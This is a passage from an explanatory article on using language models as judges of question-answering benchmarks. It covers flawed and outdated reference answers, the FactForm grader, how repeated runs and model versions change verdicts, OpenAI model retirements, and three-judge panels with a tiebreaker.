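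The timing of the search also matters, because a judge that searches months after the candidate answered may reject an answer that was right at the time. For example, one FreshQA question asks where EMNLP, a conference on language processing, takes place "this year". The answer was Suzhou in 2025 and is a city in Hungary in 2026.

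## What happens when the reference answers are incomplete or wrong?

A judge that follows the reference rejects correct answers that the reference leaves out and accepts wrong answers that repeat its mistakes. Comparing the judge with people may not reveal these errors, because the human graders usually work from the same reference. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen asked annotators to look up the facts instead. Earlier graders had used the references for Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and Feng, Zhang and Chen estimate that about 30% of the answers those graders marked incorrect were correct.

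### What the lists leave out

HotpotQA usually supplies one reference, so a second correct answer, such as "The Boys", has nothing to match.

TriviaQA's long lists of aliases help a judge recognize other wordings of the reference answer, but not other correct answers. One question asks for the largest city in Ohio. Its list includes "Cleveland, Ohio", "The Cleve" and the misspelling "Clevelnad", but not Columbus, which is now the largest city, so a judge that follows the list will reject the correct answer.

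AmbigQA's lists contain answers that differ in meaning, with one or more for each reading of the question. A judge can accept either release date for the first Harry Potter film, even though the person asking may have had only one in mind. This keeps the judge from rejecting an answer just because the reference assumes a different reading, as long as the annotators thought of every reading.

### Did long lists confuse the judges?

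Badshah and Sajjad gave the judge every accepted answer in one comma-separated list so that it could consider them all, as the human graders did. They concluded that the lists confused judges, especially on TriviaQA, where valid answers vary more.

Their evidence is the review of 100 wrong verdicts from each judge. They don't say how many of those verdicts involved long lists, give no example of one, and don't report regrading the same answers with shorter lists.

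Two of Badshah and Sajjad's own results count against the explanation. AmbigQA questions also had several references, yet the five main judges graded GPT-3.5's answers to them about as well as its answers to HotpotQA questions. When the references were removed from the TriviaQA prompts, the judges did slightly worse on average, although they should have improved if the lists had been the main problem.

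The format could still cause some errors. In a comma-separated list, "Cleveland, Ohio" looks like two answers, one of which is a state. The judge prompt that Badshah and Sajjad print also omits an instruction their human graders had, that matching one reference is enough, so a judge could read the list as a set of items that the answer must include. The printed prompt is for a HotpotQA question with a single reference, though, and the TriviaQA version may have differed. An easy test would be to separate the entries clearly and add the missing instruction.

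### How many references are wrong?

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, looked for errors in 250 HotpotQA questions. They gave the questions and their supporting paragraphs to several leading models, then read every case in which at least one model's answer differed from the reference. They threw out 66 questions as badly written and found 6 others with a wrong reference, together 29% of the sample. The true share may be higher, because they didn't inspect questions on which every model agreed with the reference. In the reading datasets they checked, most of the bad questions were so open-ended that nobody could list all the valid answers.

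Vendrow and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge which answers were equivalent to the original references, then compared the number of errors before and after cleaning the dataset. They attribute 91% of the models' original HotpotQA errors to the dataset. That figure is probably somewhat too high, since removing a question also removes any real mistakes that models made on it. But when two versions of GPT-4o answered the 184 remaining questions, one made only two errors and the other three.

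Those models were given the relevant paragraphs. In Badshah and Sajjad's experiment, GPT-3.5 answered from memory, so a much larger share of its 138 HotpotQA errors were probably real.

The closest thing to an audit of the TriviaQA and Natural Questions references covers only outdated answers. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to pick out questions whose answers change over time, searched the web for the current answers, and compared them with the references. As of July 2025, the references were out of date for 93 of 251 such questions in TriviaQA (37.05%) and 193 of 798 in Natural Questions (24.19%). The share in each whole dataset is lower because most facts don't change.

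The search also made mistakes. When people checked 105 of the retrieved answers, about 10% didn't reflect the evidence found, so some of the references labeled "outdated" may still be correct. *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (2023) reports an older, higher figure, with 48% of the answers in one re-annotated subset of Natural Questions changing between 2018 and 2021. The two subsets contain different questions, so the figures don't show that the dataset has become more accurate.

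Outdated references can also distort comparisons, because they penalise candidates that know more recent facts. On the time-sensitive TriviaQA questions, Jiang and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini gave a current answer that the reference contradicted 19.9% of the time. For Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, the figure was 9.2%. (The corresponding result for GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, 24.06%, is hard to believe. It would mean that the model knew the current answer to 192 of the 193 outdated questions. GPT-4o-mini also extracted the "current" answers from the search results, which may have inflated its score.)

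In a smaller check, Feng and colleagues looked for errors of every kind in the reference answers to 52 questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. They judged 38 of the reference lists acceptable, 11 partly wrong and 3 impossible to settle. That is too few questions to estimate an error rate for any one dataset.

Newer datasets need repairs too. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cleaned up a set of short factual questions that OpenAI had released the year before. From the 1,218 questions left after other filtering, they removed 101 that were ambiguous or had conflicting answers, then 44 whose sources disagreed too much about a number. They also replaced exact numbers with acceptable ranges, so any longitude for Lilongwe from 33.7586 to 33.8022 now counts as correct. On the remaining 1,073 questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 56.5% with exact numbers and 58.4%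 with ranges.

### Grading EVOUNA's answers by the facts

Wang and colleagues tested judges on EVOUNA, a collection of answers to questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA, with human labels based on the reference answers. Feng and colleagues drew 998 of these answers, about half labelled correct and half incorrect, and had people relabel 400 of them.

The 400 answers consisted of all 167 on which Feng and colleagues' own grader disagreed with any of three ordinary judges, plus 233 drawn at random from the rest. Two annotators saw only the question and the answer, and looked up the facts without using language models. A third settled their disagreements. The final labels were 272 correct, 112 incorrect, and 16 that were refusals or impossible to decide. Feng and colleagues weighted the results so that the deliberately chosen hard cases wouldn't count too heavily.

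| EVOUNA's label | Factually correct | Not factually correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | about 96% | about 4% |
| Incorrect | about 30% | about 70% |

These rates would change a candidate's score by an amount that depends on the score itself. A candidate that scores 70% against the references would be right about 76% of the time. One that scores 93% would be right about 91% of the time, because it has few rejected answers that could be right and many accepted answers that could be wrong.

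If the same rates applied to GPT-3.5's TriviaQA answers in Badshah and Sajjad's study, about 6 of the 21 answers labeled "wrong" would be correct, and about 12 of the 279 labeled "correct" would be wrong. This is a rough illustration because the rates come from other systems and include Natural Questions. But labeling answers by the facts could change much of the small "wrong" class, which determines half of GPT-4o's TriviaQA score. Some of the answers that the judges were counted as falsely accepting may have been correct.

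### How FactForm works

Feng and colleagues also built FactForm, a grader meant to accept correct answers that the references miss. It works as follows:

1. A language model writes up to three Wikipedia searches from the question alone. A second call condenses the results into a short factual note, or reports that they don't settle the question. The answer plays no part in the search, so it can't influence which evidence turns up.
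2. The judge reads the question, references, note and answer. It first records whether the candidate gave one answer, several, or none.
3. It compares a single answer with the references and labels it equivalent, more specific, coarser (less precise), partial or different. Matching any one reference is enough.
4. If the answer is coarser, partial or different, the judge records whether the note supports it, contradicts it or doesn't settle the matter.
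5. If the answer is different and the note doesn't help, the judge falls back on its own knowledge.
6. The judge checks a single answer for a false statement about the very thing the question asks.
7. It estimates the probability, h, that a careful fact-checker would accept the answer.

A program then turns these choices into a score:

| Result of the form | Score |
|---|---|
| Equivalent to a reference, or more specific and consistent with it | 1 |
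| Supported by the note | 1 |
| Coarser, and the note doesn't settle it | 0.85 |
| Different, but the judge believes it is correct | 0.75 |
| Partial, and the note doesn't settle it | 0.6 |
| Different, and the judge is unsure | 0.5 |
| Several candidate answers | 0.25 |
| No answer, contradicted by the note, or believed wrong | 0 |

If step 6 finds a false statement, the program multiplies the score by 0.25. The final score is 0.9 × B + 0.1 × h, where B is the score after any such reduction. The judge does steps 2 to 7 in one call.

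FactForm uses the judge's own knowledge only after the references and the note fail to settle the question. An ordinary judge has no such order to follow, so its beliefs can override a reference that should have decided the case.

### Does FactForm grade better?

The next table compares FactForm with the three ordinary judges and two forms of text matching. Because most of these graders can give partial credit, false acceptance means the average score given to wrong answers, and false rejection means the average credit withheld from correct ones. Balanced error is the average of the two. For a grader that returns only "correct" or "incorrect", balanced error equals one minus balanced accuracy.

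| Grader | False acceptance | False rejection | Balanced error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.010 | 0.821 | 0.416 |
| Looser text matching | 0.058 | 0.284 | 0.171 |
| Judge with a five-point scale | 0.071 | 0.161 | 0.116 |
| Judge with a score from 0 to 1 | 0.062 | 0.169 | 0.116 |
| Judge with correct or incorrect | 0.027 | 0.198 | 0.112 |
| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 | 0.077 |

The correct-or-incorrect judge was the best of the eight older graders tested. FactForm had a lower error than this judge only because it rejected fewer correct answers, and it gave more credit to wrong ones.

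All of these figures use DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the underlying model. Feng and colleagues also tried GPT-6.1 Terra, but not GPT-4o. With Terra, FactForm's advantage in balanced error disappeared. On the 285 labelled answers that every grader scored, FactForm's balanced error was 0.071, against 0.050 to 0.051 for the ordinary judges. This difference could be due to chance. Terra often declined to grade under the ordinary prompts, so the comparison leaves out many of the hardest answers.

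Both the evidence and the form helped. Giving FactForm's note to the correct-or-incorrect judge lowered its balanced error from 0.112 to 0.095, and using the form without the note gave an error of 0.087. The form lets the judge use its own knowledge when the references don't settle the answer, whereas Feng and colleagues told the ordinary judges to use only the evidence supplied. Because the annotators graded by the facts, some of the gap reflects these different instructions rather than better judgment.

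The sample also favours FactForm. EVOUNA labels about half of the sampled answers incorrect, so about 22% of the correct answers are ones it labels incorrect, which is unusually high. At the same rates, the share would be about 10% for a candidate that scores 75% against the references. On answers that EVOUNA labels correct, the correct-or-incorrect judge had a lower error than FactForm (0.192 against 0.244), as it did on an earlier set of answers (0.046 against 0.069). FactForm also costs about four times as much ($0.0034 per answer against $0.0008), so it makes most sense where the references are known to be old or incomplete.

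The results by dataset are also relevant to the long-list explanation. The ordinary judges, which had only the reference lists, were much more accurate on TriviaQA (balanced error of 0.065 to 0.068) than on Natural Questions (0.148 to 0.159).

### Answers at a different level of detail

Feng and colleagues print four disputed answers. The correct-or-incorrect judge gave all four a score of 0.

| Question | Reference | Answer | FactForm's score | Annotators |
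|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest city in Ohio | Cleveland | Columbus | 1.00 | Correct |
| Where in Australia Dame Edna Everage comes from | Moonee Ponds | Melbourne | 0.98 | Correct |
| Beaufort number for a gale | 8 | 9 | 0.98 | Incorrect |
| Team nicknamed the "Black Caps" | New Zealand national cricket team | New Zealand Cricket | 0.02 | Correct |

"Melbourne" is less precise than the reference, Moonee Ponds, which is a suburb of the city. "Where in Australia" doesn't specify how precise the answer must be, so a strict grader could reasonably reject "Melbourne". FactForm accepted it because the note supported it.

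The last two answers show FactForm's own mistakes. Its note on the Beaufort scale described a gale as covering forces 8 and 9, which let the wrong answer through. For the cricket team, it treated the organisation and the national side as different things. GPT-6.1 Terra accepted the same answer.

An answer that is more specific than the reference is usually easier to grade than one that is less specific. If the reference gives a year and the candidate gives a full date in that year, the answer matches, although the judge may have no way to check the day and month. Haas and colleagues found questions that asked for only a month and year but had references that were more or less specific, and they corrected those references.

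Numerical answers raise a similar problem. One question asks how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour by 1913. The reference is 200, and a model answered three per minute, or 180 per hour. Approximate answers like this were among those the automatic grader judged least consistently. Setting an acceptable range before grading means the judge doesn't have to decide how close an answer must be.

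Incompleteness is normally a fault in the candidate answer, but sometimes the reference is incomplete. In Feng and colleagues' audit, one question asked for the source and the end of a river, but the reference gave only the end. A judge that looks only for the reference would accept an answer that omits the source, and could accept one that gets the source wrong.

### Agreement with the reference or factual correctness?

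Agreement with a reference is the better measure for testing whether a judge can compare two answers. Every grader uses the same standard, and people can apply it consistently, as Badshah and Sajjad's three students did on GPT-3.5's answers. A fixed reference also lets researchers repeat an old evaluation without looking everything up again, though the age of the references then affects the scores.

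Factual correctness is the better measure for claims about how much a model knows or how often it makes things up, but it is a less certain standard. Feng and colleagues' two annotators had a kappa of 0.74 overall, 0.85 on the randomly drawn answers and 0.50 on the ones where graders had disagreed. The annotators reported spending 670 and 415 minutes on the 400 answers. One marked 113 answers incorrect, and the other marked 88. Their disagreement about the hard cases limits how precisely a judge can be measured against them.

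How answers are graded can affect decisions as well as scores. Many systems give an answer only when their stated confidence is high enough, and researchers may use graded answers to adjust that confidence. In a pilot with 141 answers, Feng and colleagues chose the adjustments using exact match, which had marked 42% of the correct answers wrong. At a confidence threshold of 0.8, the adjusted systems withheld 57 more correct answers per 100 than the unadjusted ones, but only 8 more wrong ones. Measured against human labels, the adjustments made the confidence less accurate, although they had looked like an improvement under exact match.

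On the pilot answers, the ordinary judges avoided this mistake and preferred the unadjusted confidence, as people did. On a second set of questions, they chose an adjustment that people's labels didn't favour. This did much less harm, and the harm from the exact-match choice was small enough to be due to chance.

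## How much do the prompt, repeated runs and the model version change the verdicts?

The "inconsistencies" that Badshah and Sajjad found in GPT-4o were differences between datasets. A judge can also give different verdicts on the same answer when it grades the answer twice, or when the prompt or model version changes. A judge can repeat every verdict exactly and still do much worse on one dataset than on another.

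Rerunning a judge at temperature 0 usually changes only a few percent of its verdicts. A new prompt or a new model can distort the results more, because it can shift many verdicts in the same direction.

### Grading the same answers again

Badshah and Sajjad tested repeated runs with GPT-3.5-turbo as the judge, not GPT-4o. It graded 100 of Mistral 7B's HotpotQA answers five times each and had to explain each verdict. The verdicts never changed, although the explanations often cited different facts. With only 100 answers tested, up to about 3% of verdicts could still change between runs.

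Stable verdicts can still be wrong. GPT-3.5's kappa and acceptance rate in the main study imply that it made about 14 mistakes on Mistral's 300 HotpotQA answers. If the 100 answers it graded five times were typical, it got about five of them wrong and gave the same wrong verdict each time.

Repeating the call doesn't correct this kind of error, because a false belief or an outdated reference affects every run in the same way. That is probably why a majority vote over several attempts didn't help GPT-4o with swapped references in Lee and colleagues' experiment.

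Other judges were less stable than GPT-3.5. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured the "flip rate", or how often repeated verdicts differed. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Even at 0, GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts varied on 7 of 29 questions.

Repeated runs can differ even at a temperature of 0, where the model always chooses the most likely next word. The study suggests that the likely cause is tiny rounding differences in the provider's computers. These can change which word ranks first when two are nearly tied.

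*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro choose the better of two chatbot answers, ten times for each of 50 prompts, also at temperature 0. It made the same choice all ten times for 40 of the prompts. For the other ten prompts, two runs disagreed about a third of the time. The same candidate still won overall in every run.

Random changes affect a candidate's total score less than the individual verdicts because they partly cancel out. If a judge grades 300 answers and in effect flips a coin on nine of them, the candidate's score will typically land within about half a percentage point of its average. The changes matter more if two candidates are nearly tied or if someone uses the individual verdicts.

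Newer models may be harder to keep stable, because some don't accept a temperature of 0. In *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), several OpenAI models each graded 23 students' programming homework five times. GPT-4.1, which allows a temperature of 0, gave 15 of the students the same score every time, and the other students' scores varied by at most one point. GPT-5, which required a temperature of at least 1, gave only 3 students the same score every time, and scores varied by up to five points.

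A homework score combines many small decisions, so it has more chances to change than a single right-or-wrong verdict. Still, GPT-5 followed swapped references much more closely than GPT-4o did, so it may be more accurate than GPT-4o as a judge but less repeatable.

### Changing the prompt

Badshah and Sajjad also asked GPT-3.5 for a verdict without an explanation. This time, 13% of its verdicts changed between repeated runs, and its kappa with the human graders fell from 0.95 to 0.72. If people accepted about 40% of the answers, as they did for Mistral's HotpotQA answers in the main study, the drop in kappa means that wrong verdicts rose from about 2 in 100 to about 13. (Badshah and Sajjad don't give the sample size for this test. In the main study, the same judge had a kappa of 0.902 on Mistral's HotpotQA answers, so the samples probably differed.)

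They conclude that asking for reasons makes verdicts more stable and accurate, but they found no significant difference between asking for the reasons before the verdict and after it. A language model writes its output in order, so reasons that come after a verdict can't have influenced it. If the order doesn't matter, the improvement must come from something other than the reasoning, such as the different wording of the prompt. However, they give no figures for the order test, so it may have missed a real difference.

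Writing an explanation doesn't help every judge. GPT-4 Turbo graded well with one-word verdicts in Thakur and colleagues' study. In Lee and colleagues' random-swap test, GPT-4o often did worse when it reasoned before giving a verdict.

In another test, Badshah and Sajjad added three worked examples to GPT-3.5's prompt, which raised its Macro-F1 by 2%. The examples also led it to copy their structure on some HotpotQA questions that needed a different line of reasoning. Prompts can have a much larger effect. Verga and colleagues' prompts changed GPT-4's kappa on Natural Questions by about 0.2.

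Badshah and Sajjad ran all their prompt tests with GPT-3.5 as the judge and Mistral 7B as the candidate. The results are a reason to test GPT-4o's prompt, but they don't show which prompt would work best for it.

### How SimpleQA Verified changed its grading prompt

Repeated runs can also show where the grading instructions are unclear. Haas and colleagues did this when they revised SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions. They collected answers from several models and graded each answer ten times with the original grading prompt, at a temperature of 2.0. They then read the answers whose grades varied most. Such a high temperature helps find borderline answers but doesn't show how often grades change at ordinary settings.

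The grader has three options: correct, incorrect and not attempted. Four kinds of answer caused the most disagreement:

| Kind of answer | Example | Change to the grading |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, but with extra facts or a correction to the question | Names the right governor of Assam, but says he served a year longer than the period in the question | Grade only the part that answers the question |
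| Approximately correct number | 180 stars an hour, where the reference is 200 | List an acceptable range with the reference |
| Claim that the information is hard to find | Finds no record of the Colombian footballer in the question | Add examples of such replies, marked "not attempted" |
| Partial refusal or hedge | Says the series *Severance* never states how long a character worked in his department | Add examples of such replies, marked "not attempted" |

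Haas and colleagues also added a rule for answers that name several possibilities. The grader now marks such an answer "not attempted" unless the answer settles on one. Without this rule, a candidate could list several guesses and get credit if one was right.

The original prompt required numbers to be correct to the last significant figure. The new ranges depend on the size of the number:

- Counts up to 50 must be exact.
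- Numbers from 51 to 10,000 generally get a margin of about 1%.
- Larger numbers get a margin of about 5%.

On a question about how many UN Volunteers served in 2019, where the reference is 8,282, the verdict on the answer 8,333 changed from incorrect to correct. The astronomer's 180 stars would probably still be marked incorrect, since 1% of 200 is only 2. The ranges make grading more predictable but not always more sensible. For example, one question asks for the "exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, and an answer can now be off by 100,000 and still be marked correct.

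Haas and colleagues don't report how much the new prompt reduced disagreement. They graded answers to both SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified with the GPT-4.1 snapshot of 14 April 2025, so differences between their scores for the two sets don't come from a change of judge model.

### Which GPT-4o?

OpenAI's *GPT-4o* page lists three snapshots, dated 13 May, 6 August and 20 November 2024. OpenAI chooses which one the plain name "gpt-4o" points to. At launch it pointed to the May snapshot, but the page shows it pointing to the August one. A paper that names only "GPT-4o" therefore doesn't identify which snapshot was the judge. If Badshah and Sajjad used the plain name in early 2025, they probably got the August snapshot.

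OpenAI (2026) removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but left it available to developers. That access is now ending too. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page scheduled the May snapshot to shut down on 23 October 2026. As of early December, developers can still call the August and November snapshots, but OpenAI will shut them down on 14 January 2027. It recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement. (OpenAI announced this three months in advance, although its policy promises at least six months for generally available models unless there are safety or compliance concerns.)

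OpenAI has retired, or will soon retire, many of its other models that these studies used as judges. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's lists and from endoflife.date, a site that tracks when software loses support.

| Judge | Used as a judge by | Shutdown date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Badshah and Sajjad; Verga and colleagues | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4 | Verga and colleagues | 23 October 2026 |
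| GPT-4 Turbo | Thakur and colleagues | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-5 | Lee and colleagues | 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | Lee and colleagues | 14 January 2027 |
| GPT-4.1 | Haas and colleagues | 14 January 2027 |

### Do snapshots stay the same?

*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) found a sudden change in the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, although OpenAI describes snapshots as a way to keep a model's behaviour consistent. The study used the snapshot to examine how an evaluator's preferences influence agents that adapt themselves. The measured influence averaged 1.176 over eight runs in May 2026, but was exactly 0 in all eight runs in June with the same setup.

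The study concludes that OpenAI must have changed the model without announcing it. That is possible, but a technical fault could also have produced eight results of exactly zero, for example if the researchers' program could no longer read the replies.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) looked for unannounced changes in 12 essay-scoring judges and found none. It had each judge score the same 12 essays at the start of data collection, at a day boundary and at the end. None of the judges was an OpenAI model, and the checks can't rule out changes after the collection period.

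Some providers don't offer fixed model versions. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) found no dated snapshots for the Anthropic and Google models it used in April and May 2026, so it treats its kappas for judges without a snapshot as measurements for those dates only.

Changing the model version changes verdicts more than rerunning the same version. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) compared rankings by snapshots of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. It found that 27.3% of the top 30% changed between the two versions, and 18.2% changed between two runs of GPT-5.5. Ordinary variation between runs could therefore account for two thirds of the apparent version effect.

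Those percentages equal 3 and 2 items out of 11, so the extra change could be as small as one item. But the study found the same pattern in three families of open models, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

### What happens to published scores when a judge disappears?

A candidate's score depends partly on the judge, so scores from different judges aren't directly comparable. The table illustrates this with Badshah and Sajjad's results for Natural Questions, given as the share of answers marked correct.

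| Candidate | Human majority | GPT-3.5 as judge | Mistral 7B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.3% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.3% | 59.0% | 67.0% |

People and both judges scored the two candidates, Llama and GPT-3.5, within a point of each other. But if a researcher compared Llama's score from GPT-3.5 as judge (60.0%) with GPT-3.5's score from Mistral as judge (67.0%), GPT-3.5 would seem seven points better, although people rated it slightly worse.

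Withdrawing a judge causes the same problem. Researchers have to grade new candidates with a different judge, so a change in scores may reflect the judge rather than the candidates. They can avoid this by regrading the old candidates' answers with the new judge, but they need the saved answers, not just a published total. While both judges are available, researchers can also have them grade the same answers and measure how much the scores shift.

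Repeating the GPT-4o experiment is already difficult. OpenAI has shut down GPT-3.5-turbo, the model whose answers GPT-4o judged, so researchers would need the original answers as well as the human verdicts. They will also lose ordinary access to GPT-4o after 14 January 2027, though OpenAI sometimes lets developers pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a retired model.

Open models such as Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B don't have this problem because researchers can keep their own copies. Badshah and Sajjad's panel avoids it only in part, because it used GPT-3.5-turbo to settle disagreements between the two.

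## Does a panel grade better than one strong judge?

A panel can grade better than one strong judge if its members make different mistakes. In Badshah and Sajjad's study, the members mostly made different mistakes, and a panel of three older models beat GPT-4o. Studies of other tasks have found that judges often make the same mistakes, and the panels in those studies did little or no better than their best member.

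### The tiebreaker method

Badshah and Sajjad call their panel DAFE, short for Dynamic Arbitration Framework for Evaluation. They took the idea from human annotation, where a third expert often settles a disagreement between two annotators. Each answer goes through up to three steps:

1. Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B grade the answer separately, with the reference in the prompt.
2. If they give the same verdict, that verdict is final.
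3. If they disagree, GPT-3.5-turbo grades the answer too, and its verdict decides.

The next table compares the panel, its members and GPT-4o as judges of GPT-3.5's answers. The numbers of mistakes are calculated from the published scores, assuming 300 answers per dataset.

| Grader | Macro-F1, HotpotQA | Mistakes | Macro-F1, TriviaQA | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.946 | about 16 | 0.784 | 15, or 23 to 26 |
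| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.977 | 7 | 0.824 | 17 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.966 | 10 | 0.730 | 30 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.987 | 4 | 0.700 | 27 |
| Panel, GPT-3.5 as tiebreaker | 0.993 | 2 | 0.887 | 9 |
| Panel, DeepSeek-V3 as tiebreaker | 0.963 | 11 | 0.912 | 7 |

The appendix gives a different HotpotQA score for the panel, 0.984, which is probably a copying error. Four mistakes in 300 HotpotQA answers would give 0.987 and five would give 0.983, so 0.984 isn't a possible score. It is, however, the panel's score for the same candidate on AmbigQA. The panel beats GPT-4o on HotpotQA with either figure.

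The TriviaQA result shows how the panel corrects its members' mistakes. Llama and Mistral never both misjudged the same answer, so the panel could only be wrong on the 47 answers they disagreed about. GPT-3.5 judged 38 of those correctly. Its 18 other mistakes didn't affect the panel's verdicts because Llama and Mistral agreed on those answers.

Some of the panel's lead over GPT-4o comes from the strength of individual members rather than from voting. Llama by itself beat GPT-4o on both datasets, and each of the three members beat it on HotpotQA. Badshah and Sajjad didn't test GPT-4o as a panel member, so their results don't show whether adding two other judges would have improved on its grading.

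### The tiebreaker was grading its own answers

GPT-3.5 wrote the answers in this comparison and also broke ties between Llama and Mistral when they were graded. This could have been a serious problem on TriviaQA, where GPT-3.5 had marked 10 of its own 21 wrong answers correct. But Llama and Mistral agreed on 13 of the 21, so GPT-3.5 decided only the other 8, and it marked 4 of those correct.

DeepSeek-V3, which hadn't written the answers, did slightly better than GPT-3.5 as tiebreaker on TriviaQA. It accepted 3 of the 8 wrong answers, and the panel made 7 mistakes instead of 9. That difference is too small to show that GPT-3.5 favoured its own answers.

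On HotpotQA, DeepSeek did much worse. A score of 0.963 implies that it was wrong on 11 of the 17 answers that Llama and Mistral disagreed about, although it misjudged only 29 of all 300. (This assumes the score is for GPT-3.5's answers, as the surrounding text suggests.) A tiebreaker only sees disputed answers, which may be unusually hard, so its overall accuracy can be a poor predictor of its accuracy on them. With DeepSeek as tiebreaker, the panel made more mistakes than Llama made alone.

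Badshah and Sajjad cite the 0.963 as evidence that the panel's benefits don't depend on one particular tiebreaker. That score is higher than GPT-4o's 0.946 but lower than the score of any of the three original members.

### How much does it cost?

Llama and Mistral disagreed on 1,318 of the 7,500 answers in the main study (17.6%). Badshah and Sajjad estimate that the 1,318 calls to GPT-3.5 for these answers cost $0.59, and would have cost $5.40 if every reply had used the maximum length of 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text).

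The paper reports that the method needs over 90% fewer third-judge calls than a majority vote, but its totals give 82%. The reduction depends on how often the first two judges disagree. They disagreed on as few as 4.7% of answers (Mixtral on HotpotQA) and as many as 44.3% (GPT-3.5 on FreshQA).

The saving is also smaller if it counts calls to the first two judges, Llama and Mistral. Those judges needed 15,000 calls, which brings the panel's total to 16,318. Three judges grading everything would need 22,500, so the method saves about 27% of all calls. A single judge would need 7,500, but the panel can still cost less than GPT-4o because two of its members are open models and one of those is small.

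### It gives the same result as a majority vote

With only two possible verdicts, the tiebreaker method always gives the same result as a majority vote of the same three judges. If the first two agree, the third vote can't change the outcome. If they disagree, the third vote decides under either method. Badshah and colleagues kept this design in *CLEV*, so the same is true there.

Badshah and Sajjad nevertheless compare the two methods as if they could differ. For 11 of 16 pairings of candidate and dataset, the scores match to within 0.001. In the other five, the majority vote scores higher:

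| Candidate | Dataset | Majority vote | Tiebreaker method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | TriviaQA | 0.950 | 0.882 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Natural Questions | 0.983 | 0.956 |
| GPT-3.5 | TriviaQA | 0.905 | 0.887 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | AmbigQA | 0.989 | 0.975 |
| Mistral 7B | TriviaQA | 0.935 | 0.927 |

The largest gap corresponds to 5 mistakes for the majority vote and 11 or 12 for the tiebreaker method. Badshah and Sajjad attribute this gap to rare cases in which the first two judges and the tiebreaker all make errors. But a majority vote would make the same errors in those cases.

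One set of three verdicts per answer can't produce both scores. A judge may have given different verdicts when run again, the tiebreaker may have used a different prompt, or the calculations may contain a mistake. The paper doesn't give enough detail to tell.

The discrepancy is a reason not to rely on small differences between the panel and a single judge. On Mixtral's TriviaQA answers, for example, the panel leads the best single judge by 0.044 (0.882 to 0.838), which is less than the unexplained gap of 0.068. The comparison with GPT-4o is more reliable, because both methods score 0.993 on HotpotQA, and on TriviaQA both 0.887 and 0.905 are well above 0.784.

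### Why independent mistakes cancel out

A majority of three is right if all three judges are right or if exactly two are. If each judge is right with probability p and their mistakes are independent, then:

Panel accuracy = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three judges are each right 92% of the time and err independently, the chance that all three are right is 0.779 and the chance that exactly two are right is 0.203, so their majority vote is right 98.2% of the time. The panel makes about 2 mistakes per 100 answers, while each judge alone makes 8. The Condorcet jury theorem of 1785 extends this reasoning to larger panels. If voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as more voters join.

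Shared mistakes reduce or remove this benefit. If all three judges misjudge the same 8 answers in every 100, the panel is right 92% of the time, the same as each judge. If they all misjudge the same 5 answers and make their other 3 mistakes independently, the panel is right about 94.7% of the time, and most of the benefit is still lost.

Yes-or-no grading is especially vulnerable to shared mistakes because two judges that are both wrong always vote the same way. When several models get a multiple-choice question wrong, they may choose different wrong options, so the right answer can win with less than half the votes.

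### How often did the panel's judges make the same mistake?

Across 4,800 answers, Llama made about 255 mistakes and Mistral about 384, but both were wrong on only about 26. With the same error rates and fully independent mistakes, they would have shared about 23. The overlap is calculated from how often each judge was wrong and how often they disagreed, using figures that Badshah and Sajjad published for 16 pairings of candidate and dataset.

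The panel had a higher Macro-F1 than any of the five single judges in all 16 pairings. It did so well because the judges' mistakes were close to independent.

One reason for the small overlap may be that the human graders used the same references as the judges, so the count leaves out mistakes caused by gaps in those references.

Earlier results for question answering are more mixed. In Badshah and Sajjad's *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), the same three models voted on 100 answers from each of three candidate models to questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. The vote agreed with people more closely than the best single judge did in five of the nine pairings of candidate and dataset, tied in two and did worse in two. On Llama's TriviaQA answers, the vote's kappa was 0.79, while Mistral alone reached 0.86. Verga and colleagues' panel also beat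 its best member only narrowly, and not on every dataset.

A vote can't change a verdict that all the judges share, as one answer in the 2024 study shows. A candidate quoted Neil Armstrong's words on the moon as "one small step for man", without the "a" before "man". The human graders accepted the quotation, but the judges rejected it because of the missing word. Badshah and Sajjad side with the judges here, but a vote would have rejected the answer even if the judges were wrong.

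### Nine judges with about two independent votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much judges' mistakes overlap in a larger panel of nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models' main task was natural language inference, or deciding whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli counted their most common label as correct.

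To express the overlap as a number of votes, Kohli used a formula from survey sampling:

Effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

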